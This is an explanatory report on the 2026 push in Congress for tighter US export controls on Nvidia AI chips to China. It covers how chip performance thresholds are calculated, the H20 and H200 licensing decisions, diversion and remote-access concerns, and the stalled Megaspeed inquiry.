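# The Nvidia spy allegations of 2026 and the push in Congress for tighter AI chip export controls

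## AI chips, export licenses and who decides

According to a New York Times report on October 29, 2026, US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major customer of the American chipmaker Nvidia, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang acknowledged an affair, resigned on November 12 and returned to his post eleven days later. Members of both parties in Congress used the episode to press for tighter controls on AI chip sales to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

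### What the chips do and why the United States restricts them

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run AI models. Both jobs mostly involve multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers, and an AI chip does thousands of these calculations at once. To train a model, a developer feeds it data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, also requires chips every time someone uses it.

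The number of operations a chip can perform per second usually limits training. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip can fetch a model's weights from its memory, more often limits inference, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. A chip can therefore be poor for training and still quite good for running models.

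*China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the computing power used in a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. McGuire argues that China matches or beats the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity, and clearly trails it only in computing hardware. IFP estimated that China's 2025 output of AI chips, measured by computing power, would be 1 to 4 percent of US output. Both McGuire and IFP argue against selling China better chips, but their comparisons explain why people who worry about Chinese AI focus on chips.

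The restrictions date from October 7, 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, gave military and humanitarian reasons for them. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) says that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and track its own citizens. McGuire describes a broader goal of holding back China's ability to develop or run AI at scale and so preserving the American lead.

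These two aims can lead to different policies. Careful screening of buyers might be enough if the danger is the Chinese military, but if the danger is the total computing power in China, a large sale does harm whoever the buyer is. Screening might not work even for the military aim. According to BIS, a seller often cannot tell where a product will end up, because the state works to remove the barriers between civilian and defense industry under what Beijing calls military-civil fusion.

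### From the statute to the license

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs the president to control exports of "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). BIS carries out the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which include the Commerce Control List. Each numbered entry on the list describes a kind of product, the reason for controlling it and the destinations for which a seller needs a license. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them.

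An export license is BIS's permission for a particular controlled sale. The license requirement also applies after the first shipment, when an owner sends the product from one foreign country to another ("reexport") or hands it to someone else within the same country ("in-country transfer"). It matters little that Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, because the act covers foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of American content, and the 2022 rule extended the controls to advanced chips that foreign factories make with certain American technology or software.

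The most important group of destinations for AI chips is the one under US arms embargo, which includes China. Since November 19, 2026, sellers have also needed licenses for two other groups of countries and for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying buyers headquartered in the US, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

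The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and other parties that BIS considers a risk. A seller needs a license to send them many products that could otherwise go to their country without one. In October 2022 BIS tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organizations already on the list. It had listed four of them in 2015 over supercomputers that it believed China was using in nuclear explosive work. Sellers also have know-your-customer duties, even when a buyer is not on the list.

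What happens to an application depends on the review policy that BIS has set for that product and destination:

- Under a ban, no license is available, and officials have no discretion to grant one.
- Under a presumption of denial, a company may apply, but BIS starts from refusal and the applicant has to overcome it. The Congressional Research Service quotes lawyers who describe this as "effectively barring" exports.
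- Under case-by-case review, there is no starting answer. BIS and the other agencies that review licenses weigh each application on its facts.

The 2022 rule, which news reports often call a ban, was legally a license requirement with a presumption of denial, though it worked like a ban for Nvidia's best chips. The executive branch can change such a policy on its own, whereas only Congress could lift a ban written into a statute. The executive branch did change the policy in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The revision moved the H200, a chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation, and its equivalents to case-by-case review for direct exports from the United States to China, subject to conditions. Reexports to China from other countries stayed under the presumption of denial, as did sales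 to Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere. BIS took no public comment beforehand, because the 2018 act exempts it from that step. It expected about 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

### How the rules measure a chip

Entry 3A090 rests on a number called total processing performance, or TPP. The full definition stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

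TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can in theory perform each second. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations. So TPP is the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. If the chip has several processing units, its TPP is the sum of their scores.

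Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number it multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and multiplying the chip's speed by the bit length roughly cancels out the difference in speed. BIS gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits, where the result is 4,800 in both cases.

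If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. The calculation uses only "dense" performance, which excludes gains from sparsity, a shortcut in which a chip skips some of the zeros in its tables. Data sheets often give the sparse figure, which is typically double the dense one.

Nvidia lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits with sparsity. The speed without sparsity is half that, 1,979, which gives a score of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. For Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, Nvidia gives figures for boards of eight chips. A board of B200s performs 72,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits with sparsity and 36,000 without it. That is 4,500 per chip, for a score of 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. The newer B300 has the same 8-bit speed without sparsity but is three times as fast at 4 bits, reaching 13,500 per chip. Because the higher score counts,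 the B300's is 13,500 × 4 = 54,000.

The H20 is a cut-down Hopper chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia could lose up to $12 billion in revenue*, and IFP uses the same number. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368.

| Chip | Dense operations per second (trillions) | Bit length | TPP | Compared with the 4,800 threshold | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
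|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 8 | 2,368 | 0.5 times | 4,000 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 3.3 times | 4,800 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 7.5 times | 8,000 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | 11.3 times | 8,000 |

A data center chip falls under 3A090.a, the strictest part of the entry, if its TPP is 4,800 or more. It also does if its TPP is 1,600 or more and its "performance density", TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, is 5.92 or more. Without the density test, a buyer could assemble many small, efficient chips that each stayed under 4,800. The two TPP thresholds also explain a discrepancy in the literature, since IFP's figure of almost ten times the threshold for the H200 is correct for 1,600 but not for 4,800.

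A second tier, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker chips. One of its tests starts at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 is 32 points below that. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the two tiers, replacing the previous year's test. Even so, the government has separately required a license to sell the H20 to China.

The January 2026 rule added another limit to these. Case-by-case review is open only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both thresholds, and the two Blackwell chips exceed both.

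TPP is easy to check, but it leaves out memory. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H200's TPP but 83 percent of its memory bandwidth, so it is much closer to the H200 at running models than its TPP suggests. IFP also objected in December 2025 that TPP treats work at 4 bits and at 8 bits as equivalent, although most developers could not yet train large models at 4 bits. The B300 is 3.4 times as powerful as an H200 by TPP, but only 2.3 times as powerful at 8 bits.

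### Diversion and remote access

Export controls can fail in two ways. One is diversion, in which a chip sold lawfully to one buyer or country is moved to a forbidden one. For example, a distributor in Southeast Asia might take delivery of a server and ship it on to China. This is illegal if the chip needs a license for China and nobody has obtained one, and US prosecutors have brought criminal cases over attempts to smuggle H100 and H200 chips there. Advanced chips have nonetheless reached China through third countries, as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported in September. BIS cited the risk of diversion when it added the five countries to the license requirement in November.

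Remote access means using chips in another country's data center over a network. A Chinese company can rent time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, send its data there and get back a trained model while the chips stay in Malaysia. This was generally lawful for most of the period since 2022. McGuire noted that US rules let Chinese companies rent American AI chips through the cloud but not own and operate them. The January 2026 rule made a partial exception for licensed H200s by requiring exporters to tell BIS about intended remote users headquartered in China or several other countries.

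A wider restriction came in November, requiring a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials said they wanted to stop companies from getting around the limits on shipments by using data centers in third countries.

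Diversion and remote access also require different remedies. A technical check on a chip's location could expose diversion but not remote access, because a rented chip is where its owner said it would be. Detecting remote access requires knowing who the data center's customers are.

### Congress and the defense bill

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. In the 2018 act, Congress delegated decisions about particular products and licenses to the executive branch. It can take those decisions back or attach conditions to them by passing another law.

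The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, usually called Senate Banking, have jurisdiction over export controls. A bill on chip exports normally goes to one of these committees first, and its chair has great influence over whether the bill gets a hearing or a vote. The committees also oversee BIS. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican and the chair of House Foreign Affairs, released records of chip licenses for China in November 2026.

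Few bills get a separate vote in both chambers, especially in the Senate, where a minority can hold up most legislation. An exception is the National Defense Authorization Act, or defense bill, which sets military policy and authorizes defense spending for the coming year. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Members of both parties believe it must pass, so they try to attach measures that might never pass alone. A president would have to veto the whole defense bill to stop one of those measures.

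The Armed Services committees write the defense bill, but they often accept text from other committees' fields. The Senate adds much of this text through a manager's amendment, a large package that the bill's leaders negotiate in advance so that senators can adopt it together. The Export Control Reform Act, for example, became law in August 2018 as part of the defense bill for fiscal year 2019. House and Senate negotiators still have to agree on a single text, and they can drop a measure that one chamber included.

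## How sales of Nvidia chips to China were reopened, 2025 to October 2026

Between April 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration changed the terms for Nvidia's sales to China three times without a new law from Congress. It stopped sales of the H20, allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue, and then made it possible to sell the much more powerful H200. By May 2026, BIS had approved almost 880,000 AI chips for Chinese buyers. Few arrived, largely because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying them.

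### The H20 in 2025

The H20 was weak enough to fall outside the published rules, so Nvidia could sell it to most Chinese customers without a license until April 2025. On April 9 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a license, and on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely. BIS can impose such a requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule. Nvidia said in a securities filing that officials were worried the chips might be used in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its connections to other chips, neither of which TPP measures. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 inventory and supplies that it could no longer use.

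Huang met Trump in July 2025, and within days Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant H20 licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal on CNBC, saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the reversal to a trade agreement under which China would resume exports of rare earth magnets. The April restriction had been a security measure, but the administration was now also using it to bargain over trade.

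In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD also agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in China. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had talked him down. The arrangement was legally doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control act forbids charging a fee for a license application. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published a regulation to put the payment into effect.

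Nvidia soon had little H20 revenue to share. On July 31, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden ways to track a chip or switch it off. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, but Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the chips. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, H20 sales were about $50 million, of which 15 percent would be about $7.5 million. Sales had been $4.6 billion in the quarter when the restriction began.

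### The H200 decision and the January 2026 rule

Huang, who had built a close relationship with Trump, then lobbied for months for permission to sell better chips, according to Lau and colleagues. In December 2025 Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the defense bill. The act, which Nvidia opposed, would have made chipmakers serve American buyers first.

Trump announced the decision on social media on December 8, 2025, several weeks after meeting Chinese president Xi Jinping in South Korea. Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, but still could not sell Blackwell or later chips there. Trump wrote that the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing, and complained that the Biden administration had forced companies to design degraded products that nobody wanted. The government's share would rise to 25%, according to the text of his post on the news site ArcaMax.

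The administration and Huang made much the same case for selling. They argued that if Chinese companies could not buy from Nvidia, they would buy from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which would use the revenue to develop better chips and whose software might become a standard elsewhere. Huang was still arguing this in April 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). The argument is strongest if H200s replace Chinese chips. If Chinese factories produce as few chips as the Institute for Progress estimated, Chinese companies would probably buy all of them even with H200s available, and most H200s would add to the country's computing power.

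BIS carried out the decision with its January 2026 rule on case-by-case review. One chip more powerful than the H200, AMD's MI325X, also falls within the rule's technical limits. It performs about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, so its TPP is about 20,900, just under the limit of 21,000. Its memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second is also within the limit.

An application also has to meet several conditions before BIS will give it case-by-case review:

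- The exporter must certify that there is enough supply for American customers and that production for China will not take factory capacity away from them.
- Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the volume that the company sells to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must have export compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers, and may not put the chips to military use.
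- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips to verify their performance and security.

A BIS press release, quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026), listed the compliance procedures and the testing among the agency's safeguards. The testing condition also gives the government a way to collect its payment. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States to reach the laboratory, and the government can charge a 25 percent tariff when they do. Because the tariff is a tax on imports, it avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, which had raised legal doubts about the earlier revenue share.

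Some Republicans disliked the rule from the start. At a House Foreign Affairs hearing that week, Mast said China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race" if Nvidia could sell its chips there freely, Nextgov reported. A week later, his committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict such exports, according to Roll Call.

### What the licenses allowed

The public learned the size of the approvals only on November 19, 2026, when Mast used a power in the 2018 act to release confidential licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The House Foreign Affairs Committee called the release the most detailed disclosure in the act's history (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026).

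An automated news report on the documents, J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), gives the exact totals from a BIS summary dated May 11, 2026: 879,868 chips approved, out of 3,444,160 requested since December 2025. That is about one in four. The approvals came from 21 applications and covered the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The committee picked out four buyers, whose figures also appear in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026):

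| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | about 608,000 | 69% |
| Total | 879,868 | 100% |

These are large numbers even for big technology companies. The largest training runs take tens of thousands of chips, so the chips approved for Tencent alone would have been enough for one such run, although H200s are slower than the Blackwell chips that American developers can buy. J News Network reported that Nvidia had wanted to sell Tencent far more, asking to export 445,000 H200s in a single application on December 19, 2025, eleven days after Trump's announcement.

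All four buyers are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese companies that it believes have military ties. The list mainly restricts contracts with the Defense Department and does not by itself prevent BIS from granting a license. The Pentagon added some of the recipients only after BIS had cleared their purchases, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which credits Bloomberg Law. Tencent, however, had been on the list since January 2025, before BIS approved its purchases, and had called its inclusion a mistake.

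The Commerce Department responded to the release by pointing to the January rule, which it said "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. BIS approved only a quarter of what companies asked for, which gives this some support. But companies can ask for as many chips as they like, so the approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully BIS checked the buyers it approved.

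### The New York Times investigation of approved companies

A New York Times investigation of those checks, published on November 7, 2026, found that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble them into servers. According to Lau and colleagues' summary of the findings, some had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of the Chinese military.

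Before a data center can use an H200, an assembler has to build the chip into a server with processors, networking and cooling, then send the finished machine to the buyer. If the assembler is a front company, it can divert the chips even if the buyer on the license is genuine.

One approved assembler, New Matrix, had its registered address in an industrial park on the northwestern edge of Beijing. Reporters who went there found a vacant building with wires hanging where the lights should have been, according to *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*, Peng's (彭, 2026) account of the investigation for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and the property managers had no record of it. The company was about 17 months old, and there was almost no trace online of it doing business in China.

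The reporters also found Chinese corporate registration records linking the owner of New Matrix to Wise Road, a Chinese private equity fund that the United States had put on its trade blacklist in 2024. Two analysts told the Times that New Matrix might be a front for companies connected to the fund. Peng notes that this is the analysts' conjecture, and no government has confirmed it.

The Times had reported on a second company, Maginfra, in September. Maginfra and New Matrix appear to be the companies in Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, which describes "empty offices and unknown addresses" and ties to sanctioned military suppliers. Both companies also appear in the records that Mast released. The committee said that Maginfra, New Matrix and a third firm, Aivres Systems, appeared on several Nvidia applications, and that public reports had raised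 questions about the risk of diversion through them. Mast's announcement called the firms Nvidia wanted to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts".

The findings are stronger evidence of a flawed review than of chip diversion. An empty office doesn't show that anyone diverted a chip, and a young company can have a registered address where it does no work. But the January rule relies on recipients of the chips to screen their own customers and follow compliance procedures, which a company without staff or premises could hardly do. A visit to the address and a search of public records were enough to raise doubts about the company, and BIS could have done both before approving it.

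### Why approved chips were not delivered chips

An export license does not oblige Nvidia to ship any chips or anyone in China to buy them. After BIS grants a license, the buyer still has to place an order, Nvidia has to have the chips made and tested in the United States, and the Chinese government has to let them through customs.

The BIS records that Mast released mark the licenses as "Approved, not shipped". In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few". Li (2026) also reported that month, in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, that more buyers had licenses but deliveries were negligible.

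Beijing was the main obstacle to sales. In January 2026, as the American rule came out, Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter the country, and other officials told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. China has wanted for years to replace American chips with its own, and Chinese chipmakers lose orders when companies such as Tencent buy H200s. Beijing also had reason to fear depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off again, as it had with the H20 in April 2025. Lutnick had described developers who could not do without American technology, and Chinese officials seem to have taken that prospect seriously and acted to prevent it.

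The block loosened in the summer. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, and a few other companies expected similar deliveries, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026) attributes the figures to the Financial Times. Beijing was now issuing import licenses case by case, as the United States did for exports. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). That left Hong Kong as the place to put them, but it lacks the electricity to run them, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

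In late August Nvidia still forecast no data center revenue from China, even though the first H200s had arrived (Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). Before the September summit, the company said its licenses had not generated much interest, according to Roll Call, and H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026. This is hard to reconcile with applications for more than three million chips, unless those applications reflected what Nvidia and AMD hoped to sell if Beijing relented.

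The forecast was too low. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold, but at an average price of $25,000 to $35,000, the total would be roughly 70,000 to 95,000, or about a tenth of the number approved by May. ByteDance and Tencent had received only 20,000 by August, so deliveries must have picked up in the fall.

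On November 17 Colette Kress, interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The halt was Nvidia's decision and did not cancel its export approvals. BIS licenses normally last four years, so Nvidia could resume shipments without applying again unless BIS revokes them.

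### Trump, Xi and the Democrats in September 2026

Xi made a state visit to Washington in the week of September 21, 2026, shortly after H200s began reaching Chinese companies. Democrats feared that Trump would offer him more. In a Senate speech the week before, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, said that access to advanced chips and the machines that make them should not be negotiable (*Schumer urges Trump to block advanced AI chip sales to China* (2026)). He called export restrictions the strongest tool available for slowing China's AI development.

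On September 23 Schumer held a news conference with Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on Senate Banking, and Andy Kim of New Jersey. Schumer said Trump "could take action today" to keep the technology out of China's hands, and BIS could indeed restore the presumption of denial without Congress. He called Trump the first president to negotiate away American export controls. The senators wanted Republicans to allow votes on bills limiting the president's freedom to do so again. Warren said Congress should set the policy by law, and that Huang "should be nowhere near the negotiating table" during the visit.

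A White House spokesperson, Kush Desai, replied that the same Democrats had done nothing while the Biden administration "freely let critical technologies flow overseas". He said that Trump had imposed the most rigorous export controls in modern history. Roll Call noted that the Biden administration had also allowed Nvidia to sell some chips in China. Those chips were less powerful than the H200, which remained under a presumption of denial until Trump's rule of January 2026.

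The bills had support in both parties, and Senate Republicans had already agreed to put them in the manager's amendment to the defense bill. But the Senate would not take up that bill until after the November election.

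## Megaspeed and the stalled inquiry into its Nvidia chips

The licenses that BIS approved in 2026 covered open sales to China. Megaspeed bought its Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, where sellers did not need a license at the time. US investigators wanted to know whether the chips or their computing power ended up in China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and the Justice Department later took over. By the start of December 2026, neither department had announced charges.

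### The company and its purchases

Megaspeed International is a cloud computing company in Singapore that fills data centers with AI chips and rents out their computing power. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had split off from 7Road, a Chinese video game company, in 2023. BIS gives "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed's companies in Singapore and Thailand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The group also has companies in Malaysia, including the subsidiary Speedmatrix.

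The Times put Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia products at about $2 billion. Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026) gives only "billions of dollars in recent years". At $25,000 to $35,000 per chip, $2 billion would buy about 57,000 to 80,000 chips, or fewer if the total included complete servers. That is enough for one of the largest training runs, and a remarkable number for a company then about two years old.

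Megaspeed's ownership matters because of a rule BIS issued in October 2023. Nvidia could sell advanced chips to an independent Singapore company without a license, but it needed one for a buyer anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China. A Chinese origin does not prove Chinese ownership, and US officials have publicly described Megaspeed as Singaporean. But if investigators found that a Chinese parent controlled it, the original sales could have broken the rules even if every chip had stayed in Southeast Asia.

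### Moving chips and renting them out

News reports often conflate the claim that Megaspeed diverted chips to China with the claim that Chinese companies used its chips remotely.

Diversion was illegal throughout the period. Remote access was generally lawful until the rule of November 2026, though a provider could break the law if it knew a customer was using the chips for work on weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence. So "China used Megaspeed's chips" could describe either a crime or an ordinary cloud business.

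Commerce's investigators were pursuing the first claim. They noticed activity suggesting that Megaspeed might have routed restricted chips to buyers in China, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The Times also called the suspected activity "smuggling."

There are also signs of remote access. When BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026, it also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) links the case to billion-dollar prepayments for renting AI computing power. Payments that large would help explain how a young company could afford so many chips, and renting would not require any chip to cross a border. Apex was probably acting lawfully if it only rented computing power, but not if it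 took possession of the chips, because its parent is Chinese.

The two claims don't exclude each other, since a company could rent out most of its chips and divert the rest.

### How the inquiry moved from Commerce to Justice

The two departments gave their official account in a joint statement, which the Department of Justice (2026) published on November 17. A New York Times report of November 9, based mostly on unnamed officials, had given a fuller and less flattering version. Public Trust Tracker, an online record of such cases, sets out the Times's claims alongside the replies in *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

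| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce notices suspicious activity and opens an investigation | Commerce and Justice, on the record |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Commerce and Justice, on the record |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Commerce and Justice, on the record |
| June 2025 | US and Singaporean officials inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive | Commerce and Justice, on the record |
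| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel contacts the investigators | An unnamed Commerce official |
| Later in 2025 | Commerce pauses its work at the Justice Department's request | Unnamed sources |
| After June 2025 | Justice takes the lead in a criminal investigation | Commerce and Justice, on the record |

The June 2025 inspection was an "end-use check", a visit to find out whether exported goods are where they should be and how the buyer is using them. The two departments have not published the agents' findings. The agents interviewed the chief executive, the woman who US intelligence officials reportedly concluded was a Chinese asset.

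Nvidia's general counsel has since told lawmakers that US authorities were already seeking records related to Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). If that request went to Nvidia, the company knew authorities were interested in Megaspeed about half a year before it stopped selling to the firm.

The most disputed events began in August 2025. According to the Times's source, the general counsel emailed BIS officials about the case and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The staff declined to meet the general counsel and forwarded the emails. Within hours, Kessler told the staff to handle the case "strictly by the book".

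YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) adds that the lawyer called Kessler, and that investigators were afterwards told to get Kessler's approval before any contact with Nvidia. Commerce has not said who gave that order. If the report is right, a political appointee gained control over investigators' access to the company that held the sales records.

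Companies under investigation often have their lawyers talk to the investigators, so the contact itself was not improper. Nvidia reportedly went through Kessler, which is more awkward because his agency handles licenses as well as enforcement. Nvidia was negotiating with the administration over China at the time, and that same month it agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. No public evidence connects those negotiations to the investigation.

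Accounts also differ on why Commerce stopped. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes the Times report as saying that a monthslong investigation came to "a sudden halt" late in 2025. Other outlets summarized this as Kessler shutting down the investigation for Nvidia. But the Times's sources also said the Justice Department had asked for the pause, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported the same.

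A request from the Justice Department would be an ordinary reason to stop. Prosecutors often ask another agency to hold off so that its interviews don't alert suspects or complicate a later trial. The inquiry stopped after Nvidia intervened, but that does not show that Nvidia caused the halt. The joint statement confirms that Justice took over, which supports the innocent explanation, but it omits the August emails and the pause and gives no date for the transfer. The departments said they wanted to correct "inaccurate information" in the press but did not identify any.

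A Commerce spokesperson said the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and had acted "strictly by the book", a phrase Kessler reportedly also used with his staff. Democrats in Congress are examining whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce officials influenced the investigation (Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026)).

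Singapore's government, which had its own investigation, asked the United States for help in September 2025 and later complained of "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker, which cites The Washington Post. This is surprising so soon after the joint inspection in June. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reported that by mid-November 2026, Singapore's police had found no offense but were still investigating. They had also given the former chief executive a warning and barred her from returning to the country.

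### Nvidia's own checks

When the Times first reported on Megaspeed in October 2025, Nvidia said it had conducted its own inquiry and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its products. It said its staff had visited several Megaspeed sites and seen a small commercial cloud that US export rules allowed.

Such a visit is useful evidence against diversion if the inspectors check serial numbers against sales records and account for every chip. It is weaker evidence if they see only some of the sites, and even a complete count applies only to the day of the visit. It also could not rule out remote access to the chips. Nvidia's description of Megaspeed as a lawful cloud business could be true even if Megaspeed's main customers are Chinese companies.

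According to the government, Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list four months before it gave this reassurance. The two are consistent, since a seller may drop a customer because investigators are asking about it, without having found any wrongdoing itself. But Nvidia's October statement defended Megaspeed without indicating that Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

### The dispute between Bessent and Lutnick

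The government could put Megaspeed on the Entity List without a criminal conviction if it had reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to consider the company a risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick disagreed over whether to do so.

Bessent complained publicly on November 13, 2026, the day after Huang resigned. He told CNBC that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had favored listing Megaspeed for months, but "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz (2026), in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Asked why nothing had happened, he referred the question to Commerce. This is the best-supported part of the story because a cabinet secretary said it under his own name, although he was also shifting blame to a department he did not run.

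A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, adds companies to the list by majority vote. The Trade Representative has no seat on it. Of the agencies that Bessent named, State, Defense and the Treasury would have three of five votes, but without the Treasury, State and Defense would have only two of four, one short of a majority. Commerce chairs the committee and, through BIS, drafts and publishes the rule that puts a listing into effect, so it has considerable power to delay a listing even if the other agencies agree.

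*Scoop*, an Axios report published two days before the interview, cited unnamed sources who said Bessent had confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room on November 5 (Curi and Caputo, 2026). According to the report, Bessent asked why Megaspeed was not on the list, and Lutnick said he would look into it. Kristen Eichamer, a Commerce spokesperson, called the report false and said the two secretaries "had no such conversation". Bessent did not deny the reports of tension when he spoke to CNBC.

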